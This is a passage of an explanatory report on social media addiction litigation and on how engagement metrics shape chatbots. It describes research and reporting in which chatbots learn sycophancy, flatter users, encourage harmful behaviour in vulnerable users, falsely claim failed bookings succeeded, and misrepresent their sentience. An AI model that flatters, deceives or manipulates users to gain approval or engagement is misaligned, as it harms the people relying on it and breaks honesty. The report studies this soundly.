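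Kuhl rejected this argument when she upheld the verdict. She held that Section 230 did not address the companies' design choices and that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. She relied partly on her own instructions to the jury. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the jurors punished Meta for its users' posts, although nobody can know how well they kept design and content apart after weeks of testimony.

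She also upheld the punitive damages. According to passages quoted in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), she found substantial evidence of Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for its young users' safety, and evidence that YouTube had put profits ahead of their safety. The center represents K.G.M. and chose passages that favor its client. A judge considering a request to throw out a verdict also decides whether substantial evidence supports the jury's findings, not whether she would have found the same.

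Meta's other defence relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The justices said that the First Amendment protects a company that compiles and curates other people's speech when a government tries to make it carry messages it would rather leave out. According to Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026), Meta argued after the trial that if choosing and arranging posts is protected expression, then so are its decisions about how to curate and display them.

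Kuhl had addressed *Moody* before the trial, in a January 2025 ruling that she quoted again that November. She wrote that endless scrolling "cannot be analogized to how a publisher chooses to make a compilation". A publisher chooses what goes into an anthology, while endless scrolling affects how a person uses the app, whatever the posts are. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reported that in June she again held that the First Amendment did not shield either company.

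Her distinction has some merit. The platforms in *Moody* objected to carrying posts they wanted to remove, and a rule against endless scrolling would not force Instagram to carry any post it dislikes. But Meta quoted broader language from *Moody* about platforms that "create expressive products", and an appeals court could decide that a feed is one.

### Drying paint

Critics think the distinction between design and content is a mistake. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get addicted or sue, because the features matter only for the content they deliver. In his view, a lawsuit over the features is therefore a lawsuit over the content.

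Eric Goldman makes the legal version of the argument. He argues that a newspaper editor is making a publishing decision both when choosing whether to run a story and when choosing its placement and headline size. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, Goldman (2026) warns that any plaintiff could now get around Section 230 by rewording the complaint. Someone hurt by a post would sue over the design choice that put it at the top of the feed. Every search engine and web forum makes such choices, and most can't afford to defend thousands of lawsuits.

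On 10 April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected much the same argument from Meta in a case brought by the state's attorney general. It was the first time a state's top court had ruled on whether Section 230 bars claims of this kind, according to CP24 (2026). Meta said that its features could not addict anyone without posts. The judges agreed that the features need some content to work, but said a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it blames the company for spreading information and the harm comes from what the information says. The attorney general blamed the features for keeping children on Instagram and was "indifferent as to the content published". The court was unanimous and said it did not find Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning persuasive.

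Masnick's thought experiment, which keeps the features and changes the posts, shows that content is necessary for the harm but not that the features are harmless. Testing the plaintiffs' claim would mean keeping the posts and changing one feature, as the companies routinely do in their own experiments. In one of these, Project Daisy, hiding like counts helped some users without changing what anyone had posted. Similarly, if turning off autoplay helped teenagers sleep, that would suggest the videos alone hadn't kept them up.

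Goldman's newspaper analogy is harder to answer because showing that a choice has effects doesn't settle whether the law protects it. An experiment could measure how many more papers a bigger headline sells, but few people would want a jury to decide whether the newspaper was negligent in choosing its size.

The distinction seems soundest for features that work the same way whatever the posts say, such as a notification at two in the morning. It is weakest for recommendation algorithms, because choosing posts is what they do. Kuhl avoided that problem in 2023 by reading the plaintiffs' claims as not challenging algorithms that decide what to publish. But Hollingsworth lists "algorithmic content amplification" among the features that K.G.M.'s lawyers challenged, which may give Meta one of its better arguments on appeal.

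The Massachusetts judges may also have helped Meta unintentionally. They refused to compare Instagram's features to the speed filter in *Lemmon*, because the filter had nothing to do with publishing and infinite scroll is a tool for publishing posts. Goldman suggests that this reasoning could revive Meta's First Amendment defence, which was not before the court. If scrolling is part of how Meta publishes, it looks more like the editor's choice of page.

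### What the appeals could change

The Ninth Circuit has had one chance to decide whether Gonzalez Rogers correctly identified which features Section 230 protects, and it did not do so. Meta and TikTok had appealed before any trial, arguing that Section 230 spared them from being sued at all. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, three judges held that the law provides a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. A company can raise that defence on appeal after losing, but ordinarily can't use an early appeal to avoid the trial. The judges therefore dismissed the appeals.

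This ruling matters more than most procedural rulings because companies that can't appeal early must keep answering demands for documents and prepare for trial, or settle, before any higher court considers their main defence.

Meta's and YouTube's appeals in K.G.M.'s case could settle more. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, and both left their arguments for later filings. As of early December 2026, no appeals court is known to have ruled on either appeal. Until one does, the verdict binds only the parties, and other California judges can disagree with Kuhl's orders. The Massachusetts decision binds only Massachusetts courts.

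A separate California appeal shows that suing over design doesn't help every plaintiff. In November 2026 an appeals panel refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. So a teenager who says the apps injured her can reach a jury in California's courts, but those districts can't pursue the companies there over the effects on their students.

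The appeals court in K.G.M.'s case will probably have to choose between a test like Kuhl's and one like Gonzalez Rogers's. Under the federal approach, K.G.M. could not have sued over the design of infinite scroll or autoplay. She could still have argued that Meta and YouTube knew the risks and failed to warn her, and the jury agreed with her about that too.

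## How can an engagement goal change what a chatbot says?

A chatbot company that wants people to use its product more can change the replies themselves. This can happen without an explicit plan to flatter users, because a chatbot's manner results from many separate decisions about training, testing and features, and usage metrics can influence any of them.

| Route | What the company measures | What it can change |
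|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | Which of two replies a rater likes better | How the model writes |
| Users' ratings | Thumbs-up, hearts and similar reactions | How the model writes |
| Users' behaviour | Whether people write again, how long they stay, whether they return | How the model writes, or which of several drafts it sends |
| A/B tests | Retention or time spent with each version | Which model the company releases |
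| System prompt | Retention or time spent with each version | The standing instructions that set the chatbot's personality |
| Features | Retention or time spent with each version | Memory, follow-up questions, messages the chatbot sends first |

A company can use A/B tests, system prompts and features to increase engagement without training the model on it. Suppose a company trains five candidate models for accuracy and safety, gives each to a random group of users, and releases the one with the highest seven-day retention. If the most flattering candidate brings the most people back, the company releases it. If the company repeats the test for every new model, it may keep selecting more flattering models for years, even though its engineers could truthfully testify that they never trained a model for engagement.

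### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text, so it can answer the same question in many ways, some of them rude or useless. Preference training shifts it toward replies that people like. In the standard method, the model writes two replies to the same message and a person picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on many of these choices to predict how highly people will rate a reply, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. They also penalize the chatbot for drifting far from how it behaved before this adjustment, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on.

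Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the ideal result. For any message, the trained model's probability of giving a particular reply is:

> trained probability = original probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 100%. A large β (beta) keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small one lets the reward largely determine its replies.

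Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the model initially gives a candid reply half the time and a flattering one the other half. The reward model scores the candid reply 1.0 and the flattering one 1.2, and β is 0.1. The candid reply then has a weight of exp(1.0/0.1), or about 22,000, and the flattering one has a weight of exp(1.2/0.1), or about 163,000. The probability of the flattering reply therefore rises from 50% to about 88%. If the reward gap were 0.4 instead of 0.2, it would rise to about 98%.

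The rewards come from people's choices. Under the usual statistical model of those choices, a reward gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of raters prefer the flattering reply. Training has therefore turned a 55–45 split among raters into an 88–12 split in the chatbot's replies. With β at 1, the chatbot would have given the flattering reply about 55% of the time, matching the raters.

The result also depends on how often the original model flattered. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same rewards and β of 0.1 would raise that to about 7%.

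Real training only approximates this result, but the formula works for any reward. For example, a company could replace the raters' verdict with the probability that the user writes back.

### Do raters reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training amplifies this tendency only if the reward favours it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training, increases sycophancy when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards.

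Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches of drafts, sycophancy became more common on those questions and rarer on the others. The tests did not involve live users. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for an overly flattering 2025 update to GPT-4o, an explanation the researchers consider consistent with their account.

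These reward models scored the correction higher more often than not. People's recorded choices are also less biased towards flattery than is usually assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), examined three large sets of human preferences. When two replies differed in how much they agreed with the user, people picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and about 52% in the third. Much of that preference appeared where the user was right, so agreeing was the correct answer.

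The exceptions depended on who was rating the replies. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. Raters from five countries, in a project designed to study diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared forms of flattery in preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

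A 59% preference is weak but stronger than the 55% in the worked example. How much sycophancy this preference produces probably depends on whether the reward model can distinguish users who are right from users who are mistaken. If the model can't, it may reward agreement with both.

Sycophancy can also appear when nobody has rewarded it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. They asked it factual questions and told it that its correct answers were wrong. It gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after. Yet among roughly 260,000 training examples, they found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give in to a mistaken user in any of them.

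Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that had written the examples. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one wrote every rejected reply. The large model gave in to pressure about 22 times as often as the tiny one, and OLMo picked up this tendency from replies that had nothing to do with pressure. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that training favoured the tiny model's replies, the rate fell to 0.6%.

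Given this result, a chatbot's flattery is not by itself evidence that its developer wanted engagement. A developer who reads through the training data may also find nothing wrong.

### When users do the rating

Paid raters judge replies to other people's questions, whereas a user who taps a thumbs-up is judging a reply about their own business plan or marriage. Companies also get user ratings free and in huge numbers.

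Meta tested this on real users of its assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first looked for a reaction to train on by comparing hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down with retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. Hearts had the strongest positive link. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. They chose hearts partly for this reason, so retention influenced the training even though it was never the reward.

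The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, and then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). The weight on hearts was zero in the first version, which was the baseline, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the second version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the third received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase is a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

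The engagement goal lowered the average helpfulness score by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Meta had chosen hearts as a signal partly because they tracked retention, but training on them also led the model to end conversations. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the most weight on hearts, which sometimes said it turn after turn to users who had not finished. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells and hearts go together in the data. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

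Han and colleagues also proposed using the heart predictor to block releases. Across ten earlier versions of the model, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. They would combine it with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. But a company that used it this way would still be selecting models for users' approval, even if it trained none of them on hearts.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a harsher experiment, in which language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on those ratings. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rated it well for encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket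 and got an error that the user couldn't see.

Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot began encouraging the drug use, and the booking chatbot began claiming that failed bookings had gone through. This is not very surprising, since the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward those replies.

The result was more worrying when they made only 2% of the therapy users respond this way. Background notes described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on anyone being described as gullible.

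A small minority of users who reward flattery is enough to teach a model to flatter them, because the formula for preference training applies separately to each message, including whatever the conversation reveals about the user. The model can flatter those users without losing any reward from the others.

Average scores can hide this problem: the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% experiment the difference disappeared. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying but began talking people out of their trips.

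These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies. They can't establish how many users do this, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic.

Evidence from real people is milder. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. In a separate sample of ordinary use, even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

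Thumbs-up ratings fell well below average when there were signs that a user had acted on the chatbot's judgment or script, often with regret. They stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. So the ratings seem to reflect harm only when users notice it.

### Conversation length and return visits

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company used engagement as the reward. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled each reply in records of real conversations by what the user did next. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing, or didn't press the button to ask for a different reply. The researchers then trained a reward model on those labels.

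Without retraining the chatbot, Chai had it write four drafts of each reply, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In the worked example, half the drafts are flattering. If the reward model always scored flattery higher, the app would send a flattering reply about 94% of the time, because all four drafts would be candid for only about one message in 16.

In live A/B tests, this selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A separate 30-day test on new users compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

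| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative increases, and the retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way. The paper still has an "X" in place of a few smaller results, so it deserves some caution. The chatbot was also primitive by current standards. But the study involved real users and is direct evidence that a company can raise retention by choosing replies for engagement. Irvine and colleagues report no measure of whether users were better off.

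The kind of engagement matters. Predicting whether people would write again lengthened conversations most, while avoiding replies that people rejected improved retention twice as much. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar split among users of Microsoft's Zo, an earlier chatbot, where the people with the longest sessions came back for fewer of them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that optimizing for long conversations could produce a different chatbot than optimizing for return visits.

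A length reward could also favour some troubling replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that real conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. People who want a long conversation may invite such messages. Even so, a reward model trained to predict continuation would probably score the messages highly, as Meta's did with farewells, because it learns the correlation whether or not the messages cause longer conversations.

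Chai later compared whole models this way. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes A/B tests that ranked the models by retention and average time spent per visiting user. It acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", and uses time spent as its proxy for engagement.

Simulations suggest that gains in engagement may come with more disinformation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. Engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The experiment tested posts rather than private conversations, and a large percentage increase can be small in absolute terms if the starting rate was low.

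### Personality, memory and follow-up questions

A system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation. The company might use it to instruct the model to be concise, or to be playful and ask about the user's day. Changing the prompt takes minutes, so a company can test many personalities and keep the one that brings the most people back.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment that trained models to give warmer replies. The researchers' instructions asked for replies that validated the user's feelings and sounded like a "trusted friend", while keeping every fact unchanged. The resulting models were still less accurate and more sycophantic. A system prompt asking for the same tone might have a weaker effect than training.

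Memory lets a chatbot bring up a user's job or last week's argument, so users repeat themselves less and the conversation is more personal. It can also make the chatbot more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave their histories to five models and asked for personal advice. When the models received a short memory profile of the user, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

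The way a system stores memories may contribute to sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), memory systems caused more sycophancy than giving the model the old conversations, and the step that extracts facts to remember increased it substantially.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. Somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so memory doesn't have to make a chatbot much more sycophantic.

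None of these experiments rewarded the models for engagement. But a company that adds memory because it improves retention may also get the extra agreement, and an A/B test that counts only return visits would not reveal it.

Follow-up questions are a simpler case. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites research in which targeted questions made people engage and disclose more, and other research in which longer conversations were not necessarily better. A question at the end of a reply invites another message, so a reward for continuation would probably favour it, whereas Meta's hearts had the opposite effect. A chatbot's unprompted first message works much like a phone notification. The company can vary the timing and wording and count how many people come back.

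### What can offset flattery?

People often approve of a reply because it is good. Meta's users gave hearts to answers they thought were correct and to cheerful ones, and Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. At Chai, the reward model that avoided rejected replies may have raised retention by removing nonsense. A chatbot that is often wrong will lose many users, so a company can pursue retention for a long time by improving the product.

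Developers also rarely train on approval alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out replies that take over a user's judgment, and used the reward model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. This had little effect on how common they were. That is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but a reward model meant to protect users should have reduced such replies.

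In the worked example, a bonus of 0.3 for accuracy would raise the candid reply's reward to 1.3, and the flattering reply's probability would fall to about 27% instead of rising to 88%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from amplifying it. In this example the penalty is 0.2, which returns each reply to 50%. Applying it requires reliably detecting when a model agrees with a false belief, but users often imply their beliefs without stating them.

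Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured not correcting users even when they were wrong. A small model trained on 20 sets of such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

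How much flattery remains depends partly on how developers weight competing rewards. Meta's researchers thought a weight of 0.1 on hearts was a healthy balance, though it lowered the helpfulness score by 4%.

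## Have engagement metrics shaped real chatbots?

Engagement metrics have shaped chatbots in at least a few cases, although the public record is much thinner than the one on social media. Chai and Meta published their own experiments. The evidence on ChatGPT, the most important case, comes from OpenAI's explanations and what its employees told reporters.

A company's own document is the best evidence that it used a metric. Employees' accounts are the next best, particularly when several agree. A chatbot's behaviour is the weakest evidence, because a model can learn to flatter users by accident, as OLMo 3 did.

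### What a chatbot company gains from more use

Every reply takes computing power, so each extra message costs a chatbot company money before it brings any in. Whether more use is good for business depends on who is paying.

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so someone who chats for five hours a day is less profitable than someone who asks two questions a week, as long as both renew. A company that sells subscriptions therefore wants renewals more than long conversations. OpenAI has had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

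Advertising can make extra messages profitable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reported that a leaked pitch to ad buyers in March 2026 offered space in ChatGPT for as little as $15 per thousand views, or 1.5 cents a view. Suppose a reply costs half a cent to generate. A hundred extra replies to a free user would then cost the company 50 cents. Ads at that price would cover the cost if they appeared in one reply in three, and if they appeared in more, the company would profit from keeping the user talking.

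OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar trade, in which free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

Investors also care about user numbers, which include free users who lose the company money. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, at a time when some inside the company worried about paying for its data centres. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share offering, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own plans, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026).

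Finally, conversations are valuable as data because they show which replies people prefer, which helps with training, and can help target ads. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week it started testing ads, worries most about targeting. In a New York Times essay republished by DT Next, she described an archive of medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs that users had confided partly because they thought the chatbot had no ulterior agenda.

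Most of these incentives reward return visits more than long conversations. Only ads priced by the view clearly favour more messages.

### Where advertising stands

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort". The company announced its ad plans on 16 January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, with adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. More expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that, as of 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had used them, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company was also testing ads that appear while the user waits for a reply.

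The advertising business is still small for a product of that size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August. That is less than a dollar a year for each of more than a billion weekly users, whereas a Go subscriber in the US pays $96 a year.

Advertisers can pay for views, clicks or "conversions" such as purchases, according to OpenAI. By August, most campaigns used pricing based on clicks or outcomes, so a user choosing a laptop is worth more in ad revenue than one who talks all night about a breakup. OpenAI also said at launch that it would not place ads near conversations about mental health. Ads therefore give the company little direct reason to prolong the conversations that worry psychiatrists. They do give it an indirect reason, because someone who comes back every day for company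 will eventually ask about products too.

OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's ads with a system separate from the one that writes its answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Software turns the conversation into search queries, a language model nominates suitable ads, and an auction sets the placement and price. The ad then appears below the reply. This design supports OpenAI's claim that advertisers can't influence answers. But it doesn't show how OpenAI trains the model that writes those answers, and a model trained to bring people back would increase ad revenue even if it had no access to the ads.

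Rivals have made different choices. Anthropic says it will never run ads on Claude, though Hitzig points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize the ads and posts they see on its other apps.

### The April 2025 update

The best-documented case predates all of these ads. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it flattered people so much. OpenAI published its own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gave the employees' side, based on interviews with more than 40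 current and former staff.

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. This time the changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI was less sure about the role of memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

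Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested those with small groups of users. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

Before the release, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

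The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, though some felt the model was "slightly" off. Three employees said that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's chat software, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review, but it matters a good deal whether the people who approved the release had seen the problem described as sycophancy.

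The few experts who felt uneasy had no test result to set against the A/B tests. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, but OpenAI's release process did not include one. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI therefore chose good test results over the experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

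Users noticed almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier prompt had included an instruction to match the user's vibe. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

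The sycophancy problem lasted longer than HH's four days, because the previous version, GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI had released GG in late March, and Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than older versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The post-mortem describes GG only as having "more balanced responses".

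In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. The company in effect conceded that users' approval of a product was not enough evidence that it was good for them.

The documents show that OpenAI used users' ratings in training and based its release decision on favourable A/B tests. They also list "usage patterns" among the things OpenAI examines in those tests. The claim that HH did better on daily return visits comes from reporting rather than the documents, and nobody has reported that OpenAI used return visits as a reward in training. OpenAI's choice of HH resembles how the hypothetical company picked its models by retention, except that OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings in training.

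### The return rate and the daily target

OpenAI began counting users more carefully in early 2023, according to Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025. He said the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some researchers were baffled that it would matter "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly was an important metric.

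The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 how OpenAI had connected that measure to training. ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the answers. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to a passage quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Some staff warned against overusing these signals, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

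The training also raised the number of daily users on the company's internal dashboards. In the part of the article reposted by Low (2025), one person who had worked on the model said the increase was "like a 'wow' bump". The claim comes from a single anonymous source and includes no figure, but it is the most direct public claim that training ChatGPT on users' preferences increased its use. Some of the increase may have come from better answers. The poor results in science and reasoning make that less plausible, although replies can improve in clarity or tone without scoring higher on a science test.

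According to The Decoder's summary of a separate report by The Information, engagement metrics were taking precedence in the last stage of training. The Decoder cited ChatGPT's habit of ending replies with several follow-up suggestions as a visible result. This habit is weak evidence because suggestions can be useful, and because Meta's model asked fewer follow-up questions after the company trained it on users' heart reactions.

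In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen". He said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four employees with access to the company's Slack, which makes it one of the stronger reports, though OpenAI has not published the memo.

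A 5% target doesn't show that OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering to reach it, because faster replies or a better image generator would also bring people back. The diagnosis that accompanied the target is more worrying because it presented the safer model's lack of connection with users as a commercial problem. Newsday reported that Altman followed in December with a "code red" memo, in which he put off other projects and called for better speed, reliability and personalization. According to the Journal, he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now enjoy the increase in use.

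OpenAI's safety researchers had already suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users were doing worst. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that some colleagues considered the study too small, and that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. OpenAI added the reminders only months later, after reports of severe harm. The case resembles that of Meta's Take a Break, but nobody has reported that OpenAI estimated how much use the reminders would lose and rejected them for that reason.

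### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5, the model's devoted users protested, and within days the company restored it for subscribers. In October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and customers could soon pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users were choosing it each day by then, and calculated that this could be about 100,000 people. The true number may be several times higher, because Fortune assumed 100 million daily users, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions. Users complained that the guardrails in the newer model, GPT-5.2, discouraged the relationships they had formed. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made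 me feel it".

Their attachment is evidence that GPT-4o's manner mattered a great deal to some people, but it is poor evidence of what OpenAI intended, because people also grow attached to cars and perfumes. The retirement doesn't make OpenAI's intent clear either. A company that cared only about keeping these users would have kept the model, but OpenAI may have retired it because running an old model for one user in a thousand costs money, or because several families were suing over GPT-4o by then.

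### Other chatbots

The evidence about other products ranges from published experiments to guesses based on their design.

| Chatbot | What points to an engagement goal | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | The company's paper on choosing replies that keep people writing | Documented |
| Meta AI | Meta's paper on training with hearts, which it chose partly because they tracked retention | Documented, in an experiment |
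| Meta's customizable chatbots | Leaked guidelines for messages that the chatbot sends first | Reported |
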